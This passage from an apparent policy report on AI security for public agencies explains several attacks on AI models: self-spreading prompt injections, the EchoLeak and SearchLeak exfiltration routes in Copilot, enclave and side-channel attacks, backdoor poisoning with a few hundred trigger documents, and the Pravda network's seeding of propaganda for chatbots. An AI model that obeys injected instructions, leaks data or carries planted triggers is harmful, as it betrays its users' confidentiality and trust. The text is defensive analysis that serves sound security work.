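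OpenAI had disclosed on 25 September that its automated attack tool, GPT-Red, found prompt injections that spread like a computer worm. In simulations, agents copied the malicious text into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models against such copying, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). Outside commentators want organisations to also limit which agents can write and send content. In a government, an infected assistant in one department could write to assistants in others, which might trust a colleague's email more than a stranger's.

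OpenAI's own figures from late 2026 show strong resistance, but they don't show that the problem is solved. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak. In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, had called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the design of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

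### Limits on reading and sending

If some injections will always get through, the system around the model has to limit the damage. The simplest way is to restrict what the assistant can read. Copilot works with its user's permissions, so an employee who can open every salary file exposes all of them to an attack like SearchLeak. Removing access that employees don't need reduces what an attack can expose, but the files they need for their work remain at risk.

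Reddy and Gujral propose a stricter rule, under which the assistant answers from internal sources by default and uses outside material only when the user asks for it. They argue that this rule would have stopped EchoLeak, because an outsider's email would never have been in the same prompt as internal documents. However, their table of defences marks the rule as failing to stop the final theft. The table is theoretical, since they neither reproduced the attack nor tested the defences.

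A rule of ignoring outside text would suit an office whose staff mostly ask about their own documents. A benefits office can't follow it, because its caseworkers need to read claimants' letters. The office could instead open each claimant's file in a session that has no access to anything else. A planted instruction could then reach only that file, but the caseworker couldn't compare the file with earlier cases.

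Blocking the routes by which data can leave protects it even after the model has obeyed an attacker. An assistant that never displays images from the web can't leak data through them. Lists of approved sites are weaker, as the Copilot flaws show, because an approved service may fetch an address on someone else's behalf. Varonis advises organisations to treat every such service as a possible route for leaks, and to sanitise answers before the browser displays any part of them. Finding every route is hard. Someone checking Copilot's images in 2026 could easily have overlooked the background program that opened links in saved files.

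With human confirmation, the assistant has to ask the user before it sends anything outside. This would help with an unexpected email to a stranger, provided the user can see the full text and the real destination. It can't help if the designers don't recognise that an action sends data, as when Copilot loaded images without asking. Frequent requests also train people to click "allow" without reading, so it makes sense to keep them for unusual recipients and sensitive files.

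### CaMeL: deciding what to do before reading the documents

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that combines these limits and enforces them with ordinary software. CaMeL divides the work between two models. One plans the actions from the user's request and never reads the documents, while the other reads the documents but can't take any action.

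Suppose an official asks the assistant to summarise the notes of Tuesday's meeting and email the summary to Bob, whose address is in the notes. The planning model turns this request into a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised, extracts Bob's address and sends the email. The system opens the notes and passes them to the reading model only after the program is written.

Suppose the notes contain a hidden instruction to send the salary file to an outsider. The reading model may treat the instruction as genuine, but it has no tool for opening files or sending email. The program contains no step that opens the salary file, and nothing in the notes can add one.

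The attacker could still try to change the address so that the summary goes to the outsider instead of Bob. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, because the plan calls for an address from the notes. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its origin and the people allowed to see it, and anything made from that data inherits the labels. Before sending the email, the software checks the recipient against the labels on the summary. If the outsider isn't allowed to read the notes, it blocks the email or asks the official to decide.

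The labels control where the summary goes but not whether it is accurate. A planted line could still make the reading model leave out a decision or invent one, and Bob would receive the misleading summary in an email that the labels allow.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel. It completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. That is a modest drop for protection that doesn't depend on recognising an attack. The loss falls mainly on tasks where the user wants the assistant to follow instructions in a document, such as an emailed to-do list, because the planning model isn't allowed to read those instructions and so can't plan the steps. An office that mostly does such tasks would probably see a larger drop.

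The guarantees also depend on somebody writing sensible rules about who may receive what. If the rules are too loose, data escapes through a permitted action, and if they are too strict, users face constant requests for approval. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which examines the design for use in companies, raises a concern about the programming language CaMeL writes its plans in, a restricted form of Python. Some of the language's features make it hard to analyse a program before running it and to prove where its data can go.

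Even so, *Operationalizing CaMeL* finds CaMeL more resilient to unfamiliar attacks than filters that look for suspicious wording. CaMeL is also more precise than a sandbox, because it checks the origin of the data in each message, whereas a sandbox that permits email will permit a plausible email containing stolen data. An organisation can add these checks without retraining the model, which matters to a public body that buys ready-made models.

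The design would have protected Copilot better against EchoLeak than against SearchLeak. EchoLeak's instructions arrived in a document, which the planning model would never have read. SearchLeak's arrived through the search page as if the user had typed them, so the planning model would have treated them as the user's request. The labels could still have stopped the theft, but only if the designers had counted loading an image as a way of sending data.

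### Leaks with no attacker

An agent can also leak a secret without any malicious text, as Together AI's coding agent did when it published a credential. A filter for injected instructions would not have prevented that leak.

Limits on what data can leave work regardless of why it is leaving. Reddy and Gujral recommend scanning everything a model produces for passwords and personal details before it goes anywhere. Timing matters, since Together's own scanner caught the credential too late. Labels like CaMeL's could mark a credential as something that must never appear in public code. It is safer to keep the credential from the agent altogether and have a separate program log in on its behalf, so the agent can use the service without having a password to publish.

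## Cloud AI that its operator cannot read: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A provider that promises zero data retention (ZDR) can still read every prompt, and the thieves Dragos caught had copied some requests sent under that promise. With Private Cloud Compute (PCC), announced in 2024, Apple tries to replace the promise with a technical guarantee. PCC answers requests that are too demanding for the model on an iPhone, iPad or Mac, and Apple designed it so that even its own administrators can't read them.

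Ordinary encryption can't keep text hidden from the operator of a cloud AI, because a language model needs the plain text. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to process data without decrypting it, but the technique could not yet handle large language models, according to *PCC* (2024), a review by the security company Trail of Bits. Apple instead chose to confine the text to the machine that runs the model, delete it after answering, and let outsiders check the software. Trail of Bits had reservations but called the design exceptional.

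### Apple's five requirements

One of Apple's five requirements for the system is "stateless computation", which means a server may use personal data only to answer the request and must keep none of it afterwards, even for debugging. Each server also discards the keys to its storage whenever it restarts, so anything left there by mistake becomes unreadable.

Under the "enforceable guarantees" requirement, technical limits must protect users' data even if staff break the rules. The protection also can't depend on equipment such as load balancers, so PCC's load balancers never receive the keys to decrypt a request.

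"No privileged runtime access" means that engineers cannot bypass the protections, even during an outage. Apple left out general-purpose logging and the remote login and debugging tools that administrators normally use. Only logs and measurements that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance can leave a server.

"Non-targetability" means that an attacker who wants one person's data has to attack the whole system, which is more likely to attract notice. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might physically break into a few servers. The design tries to prevent such an attacker from steering a particular journalist's or minister's requests to those servers.

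The last requirement, "verifiable transparency", is that outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers are running it. The other four requirements depend heavily on this one, because without it a customer would have to trust Apple's claim that the servers delete anything.

### One request, step by step

A PCC server can accept a request from an iPhone, such as to summarise an email from a hospital, only if Apple has signed the server's software and added a fingerprint of it, called a measurement, to a public log. Nobody can remove an entry from the log without leaving a trace. The log proves that Apple has committed to a particular version, but not that the version is safe. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days, so a new version could handle people's data for weeks before outsiders see it. They then get the finished program but only part of the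 source code, which makes the software harder to inspect.

The phone contacts PCC through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. A single-use credential proves that the phone is allowed to use the service but doesn't reveal whose phone it is. A load balancer then suggests a small group of servers. Because the request doesn't identify the user, the load balancer can't direct a chosen person to a compromised server. An attacker who wanted to target someone by internet address would have to control both the relay and the load balancer.

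Next, the phone checks each server's attestation, a signed statement of which software the server is running. If that software isn't in the public log, the phone sends the server nothing. A match shows that the server holds a key Apple has certified and is running a listed version. But the user still has to trust Apple, which designed the chip, issued the certificate and wrote the phone software that checks the servers. Anyone who extracted a server's signing key could make a fake server pass. To make this harder, Apple takes high-resolution images of the parts during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch and checks the servers again at the data centre. An outside observer monitors the process.

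The phone then encrypts the email so that only the servers it has approved can decrypt it. The relay, the load balancer and anyone listening on the network cannot read it. Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate part of each server's chip, protects the decryption keys. Each request goes to only a few servers, so a single compromised server could read only a small portion of the traffic.

The server decrypts the email, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data. The phone receives no proof of the deletion, so the user has to infer it from the software. That inference is only as reliable as the inspection of the software, because attestation identifies the code but can't show that it has no flaws. Apple provides tools that simulate a PCC server on a Mac and pays researchers who find serious faults.

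Users still have to take a lot on trust, mostly from Apple. But while a provider can break a ZDR promise by quietly changing its logging, Apple would have to put the same change into software with a public fingerprint, forge the hardware's statement, or tamper with the phones.

### Outside models and other companies' clouds

PCC originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In 2026 Apple used technology from Google's Gemini models to build its new models, and it now runs the most demanding tasks on Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes machines that combine Intel processors, NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's calculations) and a Google security chip called Titan. The five requirements are unchanged, and Apple devices still accept only software that Apple has approved.

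The move means users have to trust three more companies. Apple's main safeguard is attestation that relies on keys from at least two independent vendors for parts that could leak user data if compromised. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident record of every Google machine in the system. It planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so early users may not have had all of them.

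Meta announced a similar system, Private Processing, in April 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp such as message summaries. Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025, starting with features on its Pixel phones. Both use enclaves and attestation to keep the company from reading the data it processes. The companies launched these systems for their own consumer products, so a benefits office that wants this protection for its own application is more likely to use a hosting company.

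Several companies now offer cloud AI designed so that the operator cannot read customers' data. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes a service from the Canadian developer Cohere that gives each customer a separate system, which neither Cohere nor the cloud company is supposed to be able to read. Cohere plans to publish the software so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or export data. Other hosts run open-weight models in enclaves. Phala's *Private Inference* advertises a single tool for verifying Phala's machines and those of competitors. The available models include GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 27B, both from Chinese developers. An agency could use such a host to run a Chinese model without sending its text to the developer.

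For these services, the customer's software has to check both the processor and the GPU, because the text passes through both. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes this check with an AMD processor and NVIDIA's H100 GPU. The server uses keys built into the chips at manufacture to prove that both are genuine and have their protections switched on. The user's computer also compares the measurement of the server's software with a published one before it sends any text.

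### What went wrong at Phala and NEAR AI

Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that the three providers OpenRouter removed in the November 2026 incidents were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. The attacker breached a Phala server running in a bypass mode meant for developers. Phala runs only enclave-based inference, so its customers had more reason than most to think their prompts were safe.

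Phala gave customers a preliminary incident report, which OpenRouter lists among the providers' announcements, and then a detailed one. Citing the detailed report, Miller says the attacker got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the enclave's protection. Miller argues that a properly used enclave would have stopped the theft, which is probably true. Phala also had some warning, because Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported that Phala's live traffic was passing through software left in bypass mode.

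A customer who checked the attestation might have noticed the problem. Checking would have been difficult for anyone who reached Phala through an ordinary router, because the router makes its own connection to the host and the customer has to trust the router to check the attestation.

Phala had also been attacked earlier, on 31 May and 1 June, when someone altered customers' protected machines by giving them a malicious start-up script. Phala found out when a customer reported something odd. Phala's *Security Incident Notice*, apparently about the same attack, told affected customers to replace their machines and every secret stored in the machines' encrypted settings.

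At NEAR AI, another enclave-based host, the enclave was switched on, but the software inside it had a flaw. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) explains that the flaw was in SGLang, the open-source program that runs its models, and that an attacker used it to execute code on one server. On 8 November the attacker could have read requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users from another system.

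Miller traced the break-in to an SGLang control function that can turn incoming data into running code. The function should be protected by an administrator's password, but NEAR AI never set one, and a second bug in its own software let outside requests reach the function. Attestation could not have prevented this, because the flaws were in the approved code.

Public files showed that these controls required no password. Reviewers at teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI, had noted this in August, but they missed the two further steps the attacker used. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, also missed a weakness at Venice, a reseller of private inference. Venice's server handled the key used to encrypt each answer, so an insider could substitute another key and read the answers.

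Publishing software is therefore much less useful if few people examine it. According to Miller, the shared software beneath these services has had one professional audit, in 2025, and none of the providers offers rewards that cover such flaws. A public body considering one of these services should ask who has inspected the current version and how thoroughly. Apple's research programme is an advantage, though it can miss flaws too.

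### Attacks on the hardware

Even perfect software relies on the chip to keep data secret. Intel's and AMD's enclaves protect a whole virtual machine, a software-based computer that shares a physical server with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's data before writing it to the separate memory chips. In 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* how to get around this encryption on servers with DDR5, the current type of server memory.

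Researchers placed an interposer between the processor and a memory module and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The same value stored in the same place is always encrypted the same way, so they could build a dictionary matching encrypted values to the originals and use it to extract the keys that sign attestations. They then ran GPU work outside any enclave while still passing NVIDIA's attestation, so a customer would have seen a valid attestation even though the work was unprotected.

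The attack requires physical access to the server. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) excludes such attacks from what the company undertakes to prevent. AMD took the same position and planned no fix, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). This position is reasonable if the main threat is a remote hacker, but less so for customers who bought an enclave to protect them from the cloud company, whose technicians can open the server.

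A year later, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) made the attack easier to hide with an interposer that uses $159 of parts and takes minutes to install. Earlier devices for DDR5 were bulky and slowed the memory down, but this one runs at full speed. It makes the memory discard selected updates, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The attacker also needs control of the server's basic software, but can do everything else remotely after one brief visit to install the device.

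De Meulemeester and colleagues switched a victim's virtual machine in an Intel enclave into debugging mode, copied its memory in plain text and then restored the original settings. They also made their own virtual machine, which could contain any backdoor they chose, pass attestation as a trusted one. PCC on Google Cloud uses this Intel technology, but Apple also requires a second vendor's keys for sensitive parts, so a forged Intel statement alone should not fool an iPhone. Apple also has the machine's underlying software attested, which should make it harder for an attacker to gain the control that DDRop needs. Still, the attack shows why Apple was right not to rely on Intel's protection alone.

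Two other attacks from 2026 need no interposer. *Mior* shows that whoever controls an AMD server's software can interfere with the enclave's start-up, then read its memory or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can recover data from protected virtual machines through traces left in an AMD processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. These attacks are harder for a chip maker to dismiss, because the enclave is meant to keep out the server's own software.

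Attestation normally shows that a chip is genuine but not where it is, so a customer may not know whether the machine is in a guarded data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Proof of Cloud, a project that tries to link an enclave to a known cloud operator. Such a link would reduce the risk from outsiders with interposers, but not from the operator's own staff. For an agency, an enclave in a well-guarded data centre is still much better than an ordinary server, because reading the data would require a difficult attack rather than a quiet look at the logs.

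### Guessing the topic from encrypted traffic

Someone who can't break into the enclave or decrypt the connection may still learn what a conversation is about. Most assistants send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words, but an internet provider, a government tapping the network or someone on the same Wi-Fi can still see the size and timing of the pieces.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether these patterns reveal the topic of a prompt. The two Microsoft researchers studied 28 models, with more than 21,000 queries for each, according to CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic*. They trained a classifier to tell ordinary traffic from questions on one topic, which was the legality of money laundering according to Security Affairs' *AI chat privacy at risk*.

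The classifiers often scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations they found with the share of their alarms that were correct. McDonald and Bar Or also report high precision when there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. This is a demanding test because a classifier that wrongly flagged one unrelated conversation in a thousand would raise ten false alarms for every real target.

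The attack reveals whether a conversation matches a topic chosen in advance, but it doesn't recover the text. For some public uses, the topic alone is sensitive. A state could look for people asking a legal-aid assistant about asylum, or for a journalist's questions about a particular scandal. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a post about the study, cites 2024 work that went further. Weiss and colleagues used packet sizes to work out the length of each token and in many cases reconstructed the answer.

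An enclave doesn't prevent this, because the pattern forms outside it. Providers can disguise the pattern by adding random filler to each piece, or by waiting and sending the whole answer at once. According to TechNadu's *LLM Side-Channel Attack ‘Whisper Leak’ Exposes Encrypted Communications*, Microsoft and OpenAI had introduced fixes when the study came out, but some other vendors had not. An agency can ask its supplier about fixes before signing a contract, and turn off streaming where the application allows it.

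### The model inside the enclave

An enclave protects the prompt but does not show that the model is unbiased, accurate or free of hidden objectives. Apple's five requirements all concern the user's data, not the content of the answers, so a server running a model trained to favour a politician could still pass attestation.

This distinction matters in practice because Apple uses Gemini technology. If PCC works as designed, Google can't read the requests, but its choices in developing Gemini may still affect the answers. Similarly, when an agency runs a Chinese open-weight model on an enclave-based host, the developer doesn't see the agency's documents, but any slant in the weights remains.

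Attestation can help with one kind of tampering. If the measurement covers the weights and system prompt as well as the code, a customer can confirm that the host hasn't swapped in a doctored model or added instructions for that customer alone. Outside auditors can then test the same version, and their findings will apply to the customer's copy.

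## Texts planted for AI models to learn from or quote

Attestation can confirm that a customer is using the developer's own copy of a model, but outsiders may already have influenced that copy by publishing text that the developer trained it on. They can also influence a model's answers without affecting its training if it searches the web and finds their pages. Neither method requires breaking into a computer. The text can be a false news story, without the hidden command used in a prompt injection.

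### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

Researchers used to measure data poisoning by the share of the training text an attacker controls, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

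The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Larger models received more text, at a standard ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through this text. Most of these documents contained a passage of ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens.

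The team tried to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appears. They chose this fairly harmless fault because they could measure it without further training. The backdoor worked reliably at every model size with 250 documents, but did not work with 100. The poisoned models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data (about 12 billion tokens) and 0.00016% of the largest model's (260 billion).

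Poisoning a model takes a fixed number of documents, not a fixed percentage of its training data, so the attacker's work stays the same as the dataset grows, and there are more places to plant text. If the percentage mattered, a bigger dataset would protect a model by diluting the poison. An attacker would need about 5,400 documents to make up the same share of the largest model's data as of the smallest's, and about 155,000 to reach 0.1%. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the dilution.

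The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The team planted examples that taught a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. This worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. An agency that fine-tunes a model on its own records therefore can't rely on many clean records to cancel out a few planted ones.

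### What later experiments add

Souly and colleagues did not show that an outsider could poison a commercial assistant. They put the documents into the training data themselves, their largest model was small by commercial standards, and gibberish is a very simple behaviour to teach. They also didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive post-training. In a separate test, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

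Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed some of these gaps in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pre-training data of small models, then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer. The planted behaviour, this time a harmful action, survived the clean training. It was stronger in larger models, although the largest had only 4 billion parameters. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a customer could not have detected the poisoning by comparing test scores.

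However, the strongest results required hundreds of thousands of planted documents. When the team tried one version of the attack with a few thousand, the harmful action became rare. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, 250 poisoned examples among about 30,000 did not pass broad misbehaviour from one model to another. Between 750 and 3,000 examples did so only weakly, and not every time. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple trick, and a more useful backdoor may require many more poisoned documents.

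An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text could get in through comments on other people's web pages. The researchers inserted test comments into saved copies of pages rather than live sites. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, had comment sections. Of the inserted comments, 72% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of one openly documented dataset.

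Multiplying these rates gives 0.13% of pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the same dataset. Graf and colleagues calculate that getting 250 documents through would take attempts on between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Commercial developers may filter more strictly. Planting text in advertisements did not work, because the text never reached the part of the page that the archive saves.

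Graf and colleagues also planted opinions, such as that Boeing is better than Airbus. At the highest dose, their largest model chose the favoured company in about 72% of test questions, compared with 53% for a clean model. After clean post-training, the difference fell to less than three percentage points. Larger models lost more of the planted opinion than smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the planted behaviour. The results may differ because post-training includes many ordinary questions, which may weaken a general opinion but has little effect on a rule that applies only when a trigger appears.

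If that is right, outsiders will find it harder to give a model a lasting bias on a familiar subject than to plant a hidden rule. The bias may be easier to plant in languages with little text online, because an attacker could write a larger share of the text the model learns from. Graf and colleagues consider such languages especially exposed, which should concern governments that serve their speakers.

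### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that may have been set up with AI models in mind. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, describes it in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The network started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and had about 150 sites in dozens of languages by early 2025. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The French government agency Viginum found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs them.

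Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, yet the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimates that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. The non-profit concluded that the network was probably trying to reach AI models, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow whose stories the network has spread, told Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

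This evidence of intent is indirect. A site with few readers may just be bad at attracting them, and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) notes that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. But the network's articles can reach AI models whatever its purpose. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia pages cited the network's sites, and developers use Wikipedia heavily for training.

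### Why one audit found 34% and another 5%

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claim in 34% of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48% and did neither in 18%. In 56 answers, they linked to Pravda articles containing false claims.

In April 2025, a month after NewsGuard published its audit, Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each question from Britain and Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 8% of answers, but only four answers used such a link to support a false claim. Most of the other answers with these links called the claim unverified or tied it to disinformation, although about a third treated the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports".

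The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard tested each claim with three prompts: one that was neutral, one that assumed the claim was true, and one that deliberately tried to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Two-thirds of the prompts therefore pushed the chatbot towards the false answer. For example, NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise. Ukraine's president had never banned Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and requested a yes or no with sources.

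NewsGuard published one combined rate for all three kinds of prompt, so readers can't tell how the chatbots did on the neutral ones. It also scored more strictly, counting answers that repeated a claim and merely urged caution as misinformation, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. The two teams also tested different sets of chatbots.

The lower figure is a better guide to what happens when an official checks a rumour with a neutral question. The higher figure also includes questions from users who already believe the rumour. It also matters because people do ask such questions.

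Alyukov and colleagues blame the links to Pravda sites on data voids, topics that reliable sources have barely covered, so searches return poor sources. Three of their questions concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to those questions linked to a Pravda site. All 34 links appeared in answers to the ten questions about more obscure claims. The evidence is thin because the study used only 13 questions and nearly all the links came from one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot.

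Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also occur together. An invented event always starts in a data void, because reliable journalists have nothing to report until someone debunks it. A network that publishes about 10,000 articles a day will fill many such voids, whether or not its operators intend to.

### Measurements from 2026

The largest measurement so far is Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (December 2026). They describe a system that automatically writes questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions about propaganda stories agreed with the propaganda, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. No model was best on all three measures. Google's Gemini didn't cite Kremlin sites at all,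 Anthropic's Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and OpenAI's ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

NewsGuard's own later work is also more reassuring. Its researchers helped write 30 questions about recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which found that the chatbots answered surprisingly well.

The British think tank Demos found higher rates when it examined how five models handled claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outfit under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or strengthened the claims. A further 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them.

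For the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites had promoted and mainstream media had barely covered, leaving a data void. Both models repeated the claim in about 70% of their answers, though Claude often added a warning. Mistral presented the claim as true in about a third of its answers, and Claude in about a fifth.

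One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral gave a different answer each of the eight times it was asked, sometimes stating that Russia held the village and sometimes saying it had found no evidence for this. An official who gets one good answer therefore knows little about what colleagues will get when they ask the same question.

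As in 2025, the results depend heavily on the questions. Greene and Shapiro's low rate is the better guide for widely reported subjects, while GDI's rate matters more for work that involves obscure places and recent events. For example, an asylum officer may need to know which army controls an applicant's village, and the models did badly on that kind of question. Most research uses prompts written by researchers, so it is unclear how often people ask such questions. Alyukov and colleagues propose that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots.

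### Learned in training or found in a search

A chatbot may repeat a claim it learned in training or one it has just found in a search. The dates suggest that search explains many of the Pravda cases. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before the audit came out. Pre-training alone takes weeks or months, so the chatbot almost certainly found the article online. Similarly, in August 2026, Mistral was describing Volnoye's capture only weeks after the Russian announcement.

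Researchers could test more directly whether a model learned a claim in training or found it through web search by asking the same questions with search switched off. An answer without a link does not prove that the model learned the claim in training, because GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations.

How long the damage lasts depends on whether a model finds the planted text through live search or learns it in training. Carl Miller, who co-wrote the Demos study, explains in *AI Manipulation* that planting text for live search works immediately and doesn't change the model. He adds that more than 50 companies already sell services that help businesses get their content into AI answers. A propagandist can use the same techniques. The influence ends when the search tool stops returning the page. A claim learned in training can persist until the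 developer retrains the model, and the model usually can't tell the user where the claim came from.

The finding about 250 documents is also a poor guide to what the Pravda network could achieve through training. A model learns about a made-up trigger phrase only from the planted documents, but a false claim about the war is usually contradicted by a great deal of accurate reporting. Millions of articles might still shift what a model learns about obscure subjects, but the audits do not show that this has happened.

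### Keeping planted text out of training data

Developers can filter out suspicious text and keep records of where each document came from (data provenance). Banerjee and Aarne call this combination "data auditing" and want the records to be detailed enough for someone else to check.

Filters have to be almost perfect when a few hundred planted documents are enough to influence a model. If an attacker wrote 25,000 documents, a filter that removed 99% of them would still let 250 through. Long strings of gibberish are easy to recognise, but Hu and colleagues had the most success planting text that read like ordinary technical writing. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In a test by Graf and colleagues, this removed the gibberish but left about two-thirds of the planted claims meaningfully intact.

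Tracking where text came from helps even when nothing in the text looks odd. Graf and colleagues suggest separating readers' comments from the main text of a page and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Developers could also compare saved copies of a page from different dates and look more closely at whatever users have added. If someone later discovers a poisoned source, developers could use good records to find which models had trained on it.

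These measures have drawbacks. A reputable source can carry planted material, as Wikipedia did when it linked to Pravda sites, and a developer that drops every page with open comments loses a lot of useful writing. The records are of little use to an agency that can't see them. Publishing the training data would let outsiders look for planted text, but Graf and colleagues warn that it would also help attackers design text that passes the filters.

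Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before it carries them out. The limits on reading and sending that would protect Copilot's users from a malicious email would also restrict some planted behaviours, but they would not catch a false statement in a summary. An agency has more control when it fine-tunes a model itself, since it can record who supplied each example and have a second person review it.

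### Choosing what a search can return

Blocking known propaganda sites is the obvious defence for live search, and GDI tested it on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Content from those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But Claude agreed with the claims in 10 answers under one condition and 13 under the other, and the sample was too small to tell whether blocking made a difference.

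NewsGuard had already given two reasons to expect this: the Pravda network keeps adding new web addresses, and its stories come from other outlets that a search can still find. Even official sanctions do not keep a source out of AI answers, according to research by Reporters Without Borders covered in Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

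A public body can instead list the sources its assistant may use. An assistant for benefit claimants could search only the law and the agency's own guidance, which would shut out the Pravda network. Some evidence suggests that good sources improve answers. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that professional fact-checkers had rated. The models were unreliable on their own but did better when given selected evidence. Whoever draws up the list gains influence over the answers, so the agency should publish the list.

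Such a list works less well for a newsroom or an asylum office, whose staff need to ask about places that few trusted outlets cover. There, the assistant should name the origin of each claim and say when every report comes from one side, as Claude did for Volnoye. If it finds only Russian state media on who holds a village, it should tell the asylum officer that it has no independent source. Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines flag queries with few reliable results and pass the warning to the chatbot. They also propose that search companies work with news organisations to fill those gaps before propagandists do.

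## State influence on a model: DeepSeek

Planting text on the web is an uncertain way to influence a model. A state can influence a model more directly if the developer has to obey its laws. China's DeepSeek is the best-studied example. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and let anyone download the weights. DeepSeek also offers its models through its own app and through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to them.

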